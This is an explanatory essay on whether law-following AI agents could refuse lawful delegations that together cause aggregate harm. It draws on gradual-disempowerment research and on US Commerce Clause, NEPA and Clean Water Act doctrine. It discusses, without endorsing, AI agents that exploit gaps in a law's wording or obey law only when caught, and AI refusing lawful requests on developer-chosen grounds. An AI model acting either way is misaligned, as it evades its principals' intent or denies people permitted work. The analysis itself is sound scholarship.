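# Legal doctrines for cumulative harm and the delegation of decisions to AI

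## Many lawful delegations and an AI that refuses only unlawful acts

An aggregate harm is one that many acts produce together, though no single act produces it or noticeably changes it. Farms whose ammonia drifts onto the same nature reserve can cause one, and so can banks that each lend a little too freely. Each farmer or bank is a contributor, meaning a person or firm whose act is one of the many. Such harms are hard to litigate because a court ordinarily examines whether one defendant's act broke a duty and caused a loss, and a contributor can often truthfully reply that the harm would have happened anyway. Legislatures and courts have still found ways to hold individual contributors accountable in fields as different as environmental permits, competition law and mortgage lending.

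AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer for somebody and choose many of the steps themselves, may be creating a new harm of this kind. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations already use them to process documents, answer customers and write software. In diffuse delegation, many separate people and organisations hand decisions to AI systems, each acting lawfully and without a common plan. Some researchers think this could cause humanity to lose its influence over its own future. A prominent proposal for making AI agents safe would have them refuse whatever is unlawful and otherwise do as they are told. Whether such an agent could refuse one lawful delegation because of the combined effect of all of them depends mostly on law that is much older than AI.

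### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Jan Kulveit and colleagues made the argument in January 2025, when most AI risk scenarios involved machines quickly outmanoeuvring or betraying humans. They argue that institutions serve people as well as they do because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people leverage that doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. If AI becomes the cheaper or better option in one role after another, including decision-making, art and companionship, firms can save money by replacing people and will lose ground to competitors if they don't. Each replacement slightly reduces the need for people, and therefore their leverage. Eventually the economy and the state could run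 without much human cooperation, and humans would have few ways left to steer them.

Delegating decisions to AI could disempower humans without any crime or bad motive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls this "accumulated delegation": people hand over consequential decisions because the systems seem more capable or reliable, and choices that are individually reasonable together weaken the institutions through which humans challenge decisions and revise objectives. Humans might stay numerous and prosperous throughout. In the paper's account, permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and the lack of any realistic means of restoring it, which excludes ordinary delegation, where people keep the power to change the arrangement.

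Keeping a person in the job may not prevent the loss either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, suggests that unaided workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but produce work that departs from human values, important economic and cultural work will gradually depart from those values too.

This argument is about incentives, and nobody has observed the end state. How worrying it is depends largely on whether delegation can be reversed. A reader who expects firms to rehire people when they need them, and voters to support regulation when they object, has less reason to worry. No one can yet identify which delegation goes too far. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists the search for tipping points, beyond which human influence is critically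 compromised, among the research still to do, and warns that people may not detect subtle losses of control until they have already ceded authority.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 paper by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, is the fullest statement of the proposal to make AI agents obey the law. It borrows its vocabulary from agency law, in which the principal is the person or organisation on whose instructions an agent acts, and a loyal agent acts for the principal's benefit. A law-following AI is loyal except that it refuses to break the law, whether in the task itself or in how it carries the task out. It would refuse to extort money from a teenager, and if told to raise a company's sales, it would try to do so without fraud. The paper contrasts this design with an "AI henchman", which obeys a law only when the consequences of breaking it would outweigh the benefits,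 much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop could expose the drugs.

Developers could instead build in ethical limits of their own choosing, an approach known as value alignment. O'Keefe and colleagues object that the people who work at AI companies are unrepresentative of humanity. They cite the controversy in early 2024 over Google's Gemini, which drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw white couples. They argue that law is a more legitimate source of limits because elected legislatures make it and courts have established procedures for resolving disputes about it.

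This argument makes it harder to defend an AI that refuses a lawful delegation because of the combined effect of many such delegations. Unless some law supports the refusal, the AI is overriding a lawful request on ethical grounds that its developer chose, which O'Keefe and colleagues find hard to justify. They don't claim that law should be the only limit, and they leave room for AI agents to reason morally. But a refusal on moral grounds would need a different defence from the one they give for obeying the law.

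They also leave partly open which laws the agent should follow. They put central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law first (a ban on murder matters more than a ban on jaywalking), and suggest that obeying every law may be too heavy a burden. They consider the case strongest where AI agents stand in for government officials. The choice of laws matters for aggregate harms because much of the relevant law is in permit schemes and financial regulation, outside that core. An agent required to follow only a short list of laws might never consult the rules that bear on its contribution.

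An agent also needs a way to decide what the law requires. It could read the statutes and cases itself and act on the conclusion it finds best supported, though O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this might lead it to radically unorthodox conclusions. Or it could predict what a court would hold. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a legal duty as a prediction of what courts will do to a person who does or fails to do certain things. Prediction ties the agent to an existing human authority. Federal judges in the United States do something similar when state law is unsettled, predicting how the state's highest court would rule. These predictions must be honest, so a judge may not reason that the swing justice takes bribes, and an AI agent should not count on hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. Prediction gives little guidance on duties that courts are unlikely ever to rule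 on.

The two methods can give different answers about an aggregate harm. Suppose a statute caps the total pollution in a lake, but no court has yet ruled on what a single boat owner owes. An agent that relies on its own reading might infer a duty from the statute's purpose. An agent that predicts courts would have little reason to expect a ruling against the owner, and would probably start the engine. An agent's tolerance for legal risk also matters. O'Keefe and colleagues think an agent should probably be able to take some actions that it predicts may be unlawful. An agent that refuses at a one-in-twenty chance of illegality will turn down far more contributions to an aggregate harm than one that refuses only when illegality is more likely than not.

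Criticism followed quickly, much of it from people sympathetic to the project. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises three days of discussion among more than forty scholars in Cambridge. Some participants feared that automatic obedience would amount to perfect enforcement, which people resent even for laws they approve of, such as traffic rules. Others thought that duties for AI agents would draw attention away from the developers, or would be unworkable without some procedural rights, such as a right to appeal.

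The workshop also asked whether the agent should follow the text of a law or its purpose, a question that bears directly on the lake. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds problems with both. An agent that optimises for the letter may look for the nearest strategy that the wording fails to block. An agent that follows the spirit has to work out what the law is for, which she argues brings back the contested moral judgement that law was supposed to replace. A rule against an aggregate harm is a good test of her point because its purpose concerns the total, while its wording may cover only certain acts by certain people. An agent that extends the rule to everyone else has begun to make policy.

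Another complaint at the workshop was that a model with one principal and one agent is too simple, because real agents have relationships with many parties. One suggestion was that an AI would owe duties to a broad set of parties, possibly including the general public. Such an agent would have a reason to weigh the total harm from many lawful delegations. It would also have much more discretion than the agent O'Keefe and colleagues first described, which needs only to determine whether an act is lawful.

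### The single act and the total

Hernandez Delgado doubts that training can make lawful behaviour last once oversight weakens. Even if engineers solved that problem and an agent reliably refused every unlawful act, it would still judge each act separately, while the harm in gradual disempowerment comes from many acts combined. Kolt (2026) makes a similar point in *Superintelligence and Law*, arguing that advanced agents, possibly billions of them, could obey existing law and still make rapid small decisions that are "individually benign but collectively destructive". But he also notes that law has had to contend for centuries with systemic harm from corporations and governments, whose powers exceed those of any individual, and that its record there is mixed.

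In their survey *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo, O'Keefe and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat obedience to law as necessary for safe AI but not sufficient. They expect it to help against systemic risks, which threaten a whole system rather than one firm or user, provided the law targets the conduct that causes them. For example, competition law forbids firms to collude, so law-following agents that set prices would not collude either. A company that lets software do its purchasing, by contrast, ordinarily breaks no law. Kolt and colleagues also hope that laws made for humans would slow AI systems down and give people time to notice trouble. That could delay an aggregate harm, but it gives the agent no reason to refuse a particular delegation.

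An agent with a perfect count of every delegation in the economy might know that the total had become dangerous, but it would still have no legal ground to refuse the next one unless the law made the total relevant to whether that delegation was lawful.

For any body of law, that comes down to two questions:

- Does any law forbid the aggregate?
- Does an attribution rule, a legal rule that makes a single contributor answerable for its part in an aggregate harm, reach this contributor?

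Whether the law forbids a total and whether it holds each contributor responsible are separate questions. The cap on pollution in the lake might bind only the environment ministry. Pollution above the cap would then be unlawful, but every boat owner would remain free to go out. A rule that makes each polluter answerable for its share, in turn, has no effect if no law treats the total as a wrong. An agent acting for a boat owner could refuse because of the total only if the law both forbids that total and holds the owner responsible. Even then, a small boat's pollution may fall below a de minimis threshold, the size below which the law ignores a contribution.

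When many people each delegate decisions to AI, it is unclear who should be held responsible under an attribution rule. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, a method that collects and revises expert judgements over several rounds. In one anonymous comment on the loss of human agency, the user is primarily responsible. In another, the developers of general-purpose AI are moved up to that level because their design choices determine how much autonomy people keep. A separate comment describes a scenario in which people delegate more and more to the same tools from the top two AI companies, whose owners would gain influence.

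### A hypothetical example: 10,000 firms

Suppose an industry has 10,000 firms that each make the same number of purchasing decisions. Each firm asks an AI agent to take over all of its purchasing, including choosing suppliers, agreeing prices and placing orders. The firms do not coordinate, and each delegation is lawful. As they delegate, they stop hiring and training buyers, and experienced buyers move to other work. Once firms have delegated 60% of all purchasing decisions, no firm can find people able to take the decisions back. The 60% is an assumption of the example, not an estimate of any real tipping point.

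One AI provider serves 3,500 of the firms. Each firm accounts for 0.01% of the industry's purchasing decisions, and the provider accounts for 35%.

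## Home-grown wheat and cannabis: adding up small acts under the US Commerce Clause

In 1942, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether Congress could penalise Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, for 239 surplus bushels of wheat. Filburn was a far smaller contributor than a firm with 0.01% of an industry's purchasing decisions. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, and one of these, the Commerce Clause, lets it regulate commerce among the states. Many farmers used their own wheat, and together they affected the national price, even though wheat that a farmer grows and uses on his own land doesn't look like commerce among the states.

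### Filburn's extra acres

Congress passed the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1938 to keep wheat prices up by limiting supply. According to Ballotpedia's *Wickard v. Filburn*, the Secretary of Agriculture had to impose a national marketing quota if the supply in one year would exceed normal domestic use and exports by 35% or more. Each farm had its own acreage allotment.

Filburn kept dairy cows and poultry. In past years he had sold some of his wheat, fed some to the animals, ground some into flour and saved the rest for seed. In July 1940, before the autumn planting, he received notice that his allotment for the 1941 crop was 11.1 acres, with a normal yield of 20.1 bushels an acre, but he sowed 23 acres. The 11.9 excess acres gave him 239 bushels, according to the US Supreme Court's *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), and he owed a penalty of 49 cents a bushel, or $117.11. He could have avoided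 or postponed the penalty by storing the excess under the Secretary's regulations or by handing it over, but he did neither and didn't pay.

Filburn complained partly that Congress had raised the penalty after he sowed his wheat. When he sowed, it was 15 cents a bushel, or about $36 in total. In May 1941 Congress raised it to about 49 cents a bushel, half the government's loan rate. Growers voted on the quota a few days later, and 81% approved it. In a speech before the vote, the Secretary, Claude Wickard, didn't mention the higher penalty and said that farmers shouldn't be penalised for providing insurance against food shortages. A lower court sided with Filburn. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that he incurred the penalty only when he threshed the wheat, after the increase.

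His larger argument was that Congress had no power over wheat that never left the farm. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for a unanimous Court, answered that such wheat affects the market in two ways. If prices rise, the farmer may sell it, which holds prices down. Even if he never sells it, it replaces wheat he would otherwise have bought. Teaching American History's *Wickard v. Filburn* quotes Jackson's conclusion that home-grown wheat in this sense "competes with wheat in commerce". The quantities were considerable, since the amount used on farms varied by more than 20% of average production.

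Jackson accepted that Filburn's own effect on demand might be trivial. That didn't exempt him, because his contribution and those of the many others in his position were together far from trivial. The Court considered the effect of home-grown wheat as a whole and never asked whether Filburn's 239 bushels had moved the price, which nobody could have shown.

Exceeding an allotment also raised a question of fairness among farmers. Those who kept to the programme received about $1.16 a bushel in 1941, when the world price was 40 cents. A farmer who exceeded his allotment could benefit from a price that his neighbours kept up by limiting their own planting.

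### Six cannabis plants

The US Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to medical cannabis in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). Angel Raich and Diane Monson, both Californians, used home-grown cannabis for medical purposes. California allowed this, but the federal Controlled Substances Act banned it, and federal agents destroyed Monson's six plants. The two women sued and lost by six votes to three.

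Under Justice John Paul Stevens's majority opinion, a court need only find a "rational basis" for Congress to conclude that home-grown cannabis, taken as a whole, substantially affects interstate commerce. The court need not decide whether it actually does. The Supreme Court found a rational basis without difficulty. Police cannot easily tell local cannabis from any other, and some of it may end up in the illegal trade, so exempting home growers could leave a large gap in the federal ban. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result, but his reasoning differed slightly. In his view, Congress may regulate even non-economic local activity if the rule is a necessary part of a wider regulation of interstate commerce.

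In her dissent, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor warned that if the Court always deferred in this way, "little may be left to the notion of enumerated powers". She doubted that medical growers were numerous enough to affect the national market, though the majority's test didn't require the government to show that they were. She also pointed out that the wheat statute in Filburn's case had a de minimis exemption, which covered plantings of less than 200 bushels when he planted and less than six acres by harvest. The Court therefore didn't decide in 1942 whether Congress could regulate something as small as a cook's herb garden. The Controlled Substances Act had no such exemption for Monson. Justice Clarence Thomas thought that growing cannabis for one's own use wasn't commerce at all, and that if Congress could regulate it, Congress could regulate "virtually anything".

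After *Raich*, it is mainly up to Congress whether to set a threshold that exempts small contributors. Judges also have little reason to measure the total harm, because under the test Congress can legislate against an aggregate harm even if it misjudges the size, as long as its judgment was rational.

### What Congress may not add up

Two earlier decisions had limited this kind of adding up, and *Raich* did not overrule them. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995) the Court struck down a federal ban on possessing guns near schools. The government argued that guns near schools lead to violent crime, which damages the national economy. The Court held that possessing a gun near a school had nothing to do with any economic enterprise, and that no larger scheme of economic regulation depended on the ban. *United States v. Morrison* (2000) concerned a federal law that let victims of gender-motivated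 violence sue their attackers. Although Congress had gathered extensive evidence of the harm such violence did to the country, the Court refused to let it add up the effects of violent crimes that were not economic in nature, because the same reasoning would have allowed Congress to take over most of the states' criminal law.

In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court considered whether Congress could add up failures to act. The Affordable Care Act required most Americans to have health insurance. The government argued that uninsured people often need care they cannot pay for, and that together they shift large costs onto everybody else. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that a power to regulate commerce presupposes some commerce to regulate, and the four dissenting justices agreed with him on this point. Filburn had grown wheat, whereas a person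 without insurance had only not bought something. Roberts wrote that the Commerce Clause isn't "a general license to regulate an individual from cradle to grave" merely because that person will predictably buy something one day. He suggested that the government's theory would let Congress order people to buy vegetables, since bad diets also raise the cost of health care. The Court still upheld the insurance requirement, but as a tax on people who go without insurance.

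Omissions add up just as acts do, and the uninsured were imposing real costs, so Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and three colleagues thought the Commerce Clause supported the requirement to buy health insurance. The majority's distinction between acting and not acting protects people from a government that could otherwise direct almost any part of their lives, but it isn't based on the size of the harm.

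In 2024 a federal trial court in Texas condensed these decisions into three conditions. In the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Hobby Distillers Association v. Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau* (2024), Congress may regulate local behaviour that isn't commercial if:

- the behaviour, taken in the aggregate, substantially affects interstate commerce;
- the rule serves a comprehensive statute that regulates commerce; and
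- the wider regulation needs the rule in order to be effective.

### Home distilling and the attempts to overturn *Raich*

The Texas case concerned a federal ban on distilling spirits at home, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to five years in prison. Scott McNutt, who distilled fuel alcohol legally and wanted to try making drinks, sued with the Hobby Distillers Association and three of its other members. The court assumed the first condition was met and held that the government had failed to meet the other two. Federal alcohol law covers permits, bulk sales, labels and unfair competition. It doesn't control how much distillers produce, whereas the 1938 Act controlled how much wheat farmers produced, and it isn't meant to eliminate a market, as the Controlled Substances Act is. This reasoning oddly implies that Congress can reach smaller private acts when it controls a market more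 completely.

On appeal the government dropped its Commerce Clause argument and relied on Congress's power to tax. The harm again came from many small acts added together. In the 1860s distillers were hiding small stills in the cellars and garrets of large cities, and a committee of the House of Representatives estimated that at least seven-eighths of all spirits escaped the tax. Congress responded by banning stills in homes, even for people who would have paid the tax. In *McNutt v. US Department of Justice*, Jones (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit appeals court on 10 April, held that the ban exceeded the taxing power. She reasoned that it reduces revenue because it stops taxable spirits from being made, and that if Congress could forbid an activity merely because people might hide taxable products at home, it could make remote work a crime. She did not rule on the commerce power because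 the government had dropped that argument.

Eleven days later the Sixth Circuit upheld the same ban against John Ream, an Ohio brewpub owner who wanted to make whisky for himself. The judges relied on the long record of tax evasion, which they thought distinguished distilling from baking bread or sewing clothes at home. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) defended the Sixth Circuit's position for the Justice Department in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. They cited a 1902 decision in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid foreign objects in tobacco packages without exempting objects too small to affect the tax. On that view Congress needs no de minimis threshold under its taxing power either.

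The Supreme Court agreed on 19 October 2026 to review the Fifth Circuit's decision (Kunzelman, 2026, *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits*) but has not yet ruled. The distillers' brief is due on 13 January 2027, according to the docket for *Department of Justice, et al., Petitioner v. Scott McNutt, et al* (US Supreme Court, 2026). The government's question to the Court concerns only the taxing power, so a ruling for the hobby distillers could leave the law on adding up small acts unchanged. Ream (2026) went further in his own petition and asked the Court to overrule *Raich* or at least confine it. In late November the docket for *John Ream, Petitioner v. Department of the Treasury, et al* (US Supreme Court, 2026) still showed no decision on whether to hear him.

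Cannabis companies had already challenged *Raich* directly and failed. MJBizDaily's *US Supreme Court rejects federal marijuana prohibition challenge* reported that a Massachusetts retailer, a grower, the head of a delivery service and the larger company Verano argued that the decision's factual basis had disappeared because more than two dozen states now allow adults to use cannabis. Their argument had some support on the Court, where Justice Thomas had written in 2021 that later federal policy had greatly undermined the reasoning of *Raich* (NORML, *SCOTUS*, 2025). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also backed the companies in its *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (Berry, Skorup and Xenos, 2025).

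In December 2025 the Court declined to hear the case, so the companies' loss in the First Circuit became final. Harris Sliwoski's *Canna Provisions v. Bondi* notes that the Court gave no reasons and no justice dissented. Lower courts must still apply *Raich*, although the refusal doesn't endorse it.

### A power to legislate

No act in these cases became unlawful because of what many such acts added up to. Filburn owed money because he had broken a quota statute. If more than a third of the growers who voted in May 1941 had opposed the quota, the Secretary would have had to suspend it, and Filburn could have threshed the same 239 bushels without penalty, even though the national surplus would have been at least as large. Monson's plants were illegal under the Controlled Substances Act whether or not anyone else in California grew cannabis, and the total mattered only to whether Congress had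 the power to pass the ban.

The Commerce Clause itself therefore doesn't prohibit any aggregate effect, and it contains no attribution rule. It allows Congress to enact a prohibition or an attribution rule, within the limits of *Lopez*, *Morrison* and the insurance case. A contributor has no duty until Congress does so, but after that he can't escape it by proving that his own share is negligible. The duty in the 1938 Act was also easy to apply, because Filburn only had to compare his fields with his own allotment. If the limit had depended on a running total, he would also have needed to know what other farmers had sown.

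Suppose Filburn had told a law-following AI to sow all 23 acres. Before the 1938 Act, the AI would have sown them, even if it knew for certain that surplus wheat was ruining farmers across the country. Once a quota was in force, it would have had a legal reason to refuse if he meant to thresh the excess and keep it without paying the penalty. It could still have sown the extra acres if he had agreed to store the surplus or hand it over to the Secretary.

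## US federal environmental law and the effects of other people's projects

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they carry it out, pay for it or permit it. For most of the period from 1978 to 2025, agencies also had to include the effects of other people's projects, under a regulation. NEPA was therefore one of the few laws that required someone to add up the harm from many contributors before the next one could go ahead.

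The review has up to three stages (R Street Institute, *BAAJA Blast Part 2*, 2026). An agency first checks whether the project falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of projects that normally have no significant effect. If it doesn't, the agency writes a fairly short environmental assessment to find out whether the effects could be significant. If they could, it must prepare a full environmental impact statement, which analyses the project and its alternatives (Congressional Research Service, *Environmental Reviews and the 118th Congress*, 2023).

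NEPA does not require any particular outcome, so an agency that has accurately described serious damage may still approve the project. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a ski resort, the Supreme Court held that the act prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones.

### The tenth gravel pit

The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, wrote the 1978 regulation. The regulation defined a cumulative impact as the effect of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever carries them out. Such impacts could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions" over time, which is very close to the definition of an aggregate harm.

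Suppose a river naturally carries 10 milligrams of fine sediment per litre, and trout eggs suffocate once it carries 29. Nine gravel pits along the banks each add 2 milligrams, so the river now carries 28. A company applies to open a tenth pit on federal land. On an untouched river this pit would raise the sediment from 10 to 12 and harm nothing, so an agency that considered it alone could call the effect insignificant. Under the 1978 regulation the agency had to add the pit to the other nine and report that the sediment would reach 30.

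The sum could also determine how much review the pit needed. The regulation required agencies to treat an action as significant if they could reasonably expect a cumulatively significant effect, and they couldn't avoid this by splitting the action into small parts. The tenth company would probably have had to wait for a full impact statement, while the first had needed only an assessment for an identical pit. The nine existing operators had no new obligations. The agency could approve the pit once it had published the figure of 30.

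### The rule's removal, return and rescission

The council repealed the definition in 2020, during Donald Trump's first presidency, arguing that it had drawn agencies into long studies of remote effects. Under the new rule, an effect counted only if it was reasonably foreseeable and had a reasonably close causal relationship to the proposed action. The council restored cumulative effects in 2022, under Joe Biden, then rescinded all its NEPA regulations in February 2025, under Trump again. Trump had just revoked the 1977 presidential order on which the council based its power to bind other agencies. A few months earlier, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington had written that the council never had that power. Each agency now relies on the statute and its own procedures.

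The statute doesn't mention cumulative effects. Since 2023 it has required agencies to study the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of the proposed agency action". Before the regulation existed, the Supreme Court said in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976) that when several coal proposals with a combined effect on one region are pending together before an agency, the agency must consider them together. The Court based this requirement on the statute itself, so rescinding the regulation didn't remove it. But it covers only proposals that are pending together, so it wouldn't bring in the nine old pits.

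### A railway and the oil wells it would serve

On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed the duty further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A group of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway connecting the Uinta Basin's oil fields to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, approved it after preparing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court found the statement inadequate because the Board hadn't fully examined the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil on the Gulf Coast.

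The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, reasoned that the statute's "proposed action" is the project at hand. If a railway leads somebody else to drill a well, the well is a separate project, and the Board need not study its effects even if it can foresee them. The Board also had no authority over wells or refineries. The railway's own effects still count even if they appear far away or years later, as when run-off from construction kills fish downstream. Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two other justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board had no legal power to reject the railway over what people would do with the oil.

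Kavanaugh also told courts to defer to agencies on how widely to look at a project's effects. In *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*, Waters (2026) describes this as substantial deference on both the scope and the detail of an environmental impact statement. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, the environmental lawyer David Bookbinder (2026) interprets the ruling as ending the study of indirect effects. That goes a little too far, because agencies that no longer have to analyse separate projects may still choose to, and courts must defer to that choice.

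The decision only partly fits the gravel pit case. The wells in Utah were projects that the railway might cause, whereas the nine pits already exist and the tenth didn't cause them. An agency that describes the river accurately has to start from 28 milligrams, and the death of the trout at 30 is arguably an effect of the tenth pit on the river as it is now. The agency can much more easily leave out an eleventh pit, for which another company has applied upstream, because it is a separate project. On this reading, the agency still counts past contributors as part of the background but can mostly ignore future ones.

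### The 2026 permitting act

Congress has since rewritten much of NEPA. Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026, and CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul in decades of federal permitting for energy and infrastructure projects. The Senate had passed a revised version of the bill on 19 November. That version, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), describes the product of a NEPA review as "an informational document" and says that nothing in the act mandates a particular outcome. The Supreme Court had long held this, and it is now in the statute.

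It is not settled whether agencies may still count the effects of separate projects. The Senate's statement of purpose refers to the reasonably foreseeable effects of "major Federal actions", which neither includes nor excludes the effects of other projects. Waters (2026), in *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review*, reports that under the bill agencies would leave out effects related to separate existing or future projects. But Waters describes the September bill, which the Senate later revised. The House had also passed the SPEED Act, a different bill with a narrower definition of effects, in December 2025, so the exclusion may appear only in that bill. If the signed act contains the exclusion, an agency could not count the eleventh pit, and people would argue over whether the nine existing pits still belonged in the description of the river. Without the exclusion, the agency would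 still decide whether to count other projects' effects, as under *Seven County*.

Agencies will provide some of the answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), a summary of the September bill, says every agency must revise its NEPA procedures within 180 days of enactment, which would be the beginning of June 2027. It also describes a longer list of projects that don't count as major federal actions and so need no review. Johansson (2026), in *BAAJA and NEPA*, gives the example of repairs to small infrastructure costing less than $10 million, subject to conditions. Small projects are natural candidates for such lists, and when no agency reviews a project, its effects aren't added to those of other projects.

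The changes to court review are clearer. Plaintiffs used to have six years to challenge a NEPA review. Johansson reports that the Senate's bill cut this to 150 days for certain federal decisions. According to *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, by Democrats on the Senate's energy (ENR) and environment (EPW) committees, plaintiffs must also have taken part in the public comment period, unless that period came before the act. Most cases go directly to the appeals court for the region where the project is. In Bookbinder's reading of the September bill, plaintiffs may sue only over issues they raised themselves, and must show "direct harm", which the bill does not define. Having to show direct harm could be a serious obstacle in a case about aggregate harm. For example, an angler downstream of ten pits would struggle to show that the tenth had harmed him directly.

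The biggest change limits what courts can do when plaintiffs win. Courts could previously cancel a permit that rested on a deficient review. Bookbinder explains in *The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) that under the Senate's revised text, they may only send the review back for correction, and the permit stays in force in the meantime. He expects agencies to put as little work as possible into their reviews, since a bad one no longer endangers the project. He also notes that agencies need not consider research published after they announce a review, so they could ignore a new study showing how close the river was to its limit.

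Bookbinder concedes that the loss is smaller than it looks. Courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits over NEPA errors, because an agency usually fixed the document and approved the same project again.

Other critics object to the same provisions. In *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a letter from scholars of environmental law, Camacho, Glicksman, Andreen and colleagues (2026) complain that the act offers no remedy for a proven violation and that Congress held no hearing on it. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group, is more worried about a section that makes federal permits very hard to revoke or alter. This section may matter more than NEPA for aggregate harm, because a regulator that discovers in 2035 that a river has too many pits will have less power to tighten the permits it has already issued.

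Supporters care mostly about delay. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, found that projects needing an impact statement took 4.5 years on average to complete the process, and that almost a tenth took more than ten years. Waters cites a White House analysis which found that a typical major statement had grown from about 400 pages in the 1970s to roughly 1,700, and that even unsuccessful lawsuits delayed projects by a median of 18 months. Clean energy projects are delayed too. C2ES Action, which campaigns for clean energy, expects the act to lower electricity prices and cut carbon emissions from power plants (*Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, 2026). NRDC (2026), a large environmental organisation, welcomed the parts on transmission lines but opposed the bill because of its effect on environmental safeguards.

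C2ES Action also paid the law firm Arnold & Porter for an opinion on the critics' claims. The firm concluded that NEPA would probably remain meaningful, because the bill mostly preserves remedies under other statutes, and agencies will still rely on their NEPA analysis when they defend permits under those statutes. This is plausible where another statute limits the harm. Where none does, the duty to add up separate contributions depends entirely on courts' power to enforce it, and the bill removes most of that power.

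### San Francisco's sewage

The Clean Water Act of 1972 binds polluters directly. Nobody may discharge pollutants from a pipe or similar source into the waters it covers without a permit, which limits what the holder may release. States also set water quality standards, which describe how clean a river, lake or stretch of coast should be, whoever pollutes it.

San Francisco's Oceanside plant treats sewage and rainwater that arrive through the same pipes. In heavy storms the system overflows into the Pacific. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the state renewed the plant's permit in 2019, they added a condition that the plant must not contribute to a violation of any applicable water quality standard. This attribution rule was very demanding because the lawfulness of the city's discharge depended on the state of the ocean, which other people were also polluting, and the permit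 didn't specify how much the city had to cut.

The Supreme Court struck the condition down by five votes to four in *City and County of San Francisco v. EPA*, on 4 March 2025. Justice Samuel Alito called such conditions "end-result" requirements. The statute lets regulators impose limitations that are necessary to meet water quality standards, and he took this to mean that the regulator must work out what a discharger has to do and put that in the permit. Three further arguments supported this reading:

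- Before 1972, federal law had let the government act against polluters when the water became too dirty. Officials then had to work backwards from a polluted river to the people responsible, which rarely succeeded, and Congress replaced that system with permits.
- A discharger that keeps to its permit is ordinarily safe from prosecution and lawsuits. This protection would be worth little if the holder could follow every specific instruction and still face large daily fines because the water was dirty.
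- Several dischargers often use the same water, and the statute has no method for dividing the blame among them afterwards.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by the three liberal justices, dissented on this point. She argued that in ordinary English a limitation can state a result and leave the means to the person it binds. The EPA sometimes lacks the information to write precise limits, often because the discharger hasn't supplied it, and a general condition protects the water until it gets that information. Barrett worried that without that option regulators may delay or refuse permits. If a particular condition is unreasonable, the permit holder can challenge it on that ground.

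Barrett's reading of the word seems the more natural one. Alito's argument about several dischargers is harder to answer, because a city that can measure its own discharge still can't control what others release. The ruling interprets one statute, so Congress could authorise end-result conditions. The Court rejected San Francisco's broader claim that permits may only limit the discharge itself, so a regulator can still require specific practices, such as maintaining the sewers or storing storm water.

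### Pollution budgets

The Clean Water Act already has a way to do the sum in advance. When a water body fails its standards despite the ordinary permit limits, the state must calculate a total maximum daily load, which is the largest amount of a pollutant that the water can take in and still meet the standard. If the state's calculation is inadequate, the EPA makes its own. The budget has three parts:

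total load = shares for permitted dischargers + shares for other sources + margin of safety

Suppose a lake can absorb 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day. The state keeps 10 as a margin for error, assigns 40 to farm run-off and natural sources, and divides the remaining 50 among four sewage plants. If one plant is allocated 12 but now releases 20, its next permit has to be consistent with the allocation of 12. Like Filburn with his acreage allotment, the operator only has to compare its own output with its own allocation. A federal regulation also restricts permits for new dischargers where the water already fails its standard. New Jersey's law on already polluted communities takes this kind of restriction further.

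The farms are the weak point, because the act requires no federal permit for fertiliser that rain washes off fields rather than through a pipe. Their 40 kilograms are a target, which the state may or may not make rules to meet. If the farms release 70, the lake fails to meet its standard even though every sewage plant has kept within its legal limit. The EPA's 2010 budget for Chesapeake Bay allows 185.9 million pounds of nitrogen a year from six states and the District of Columbia. Farm groups sued over it and lost on appeal in 2015, but controlling run-off from fields still depends largely on what the states choose to do.

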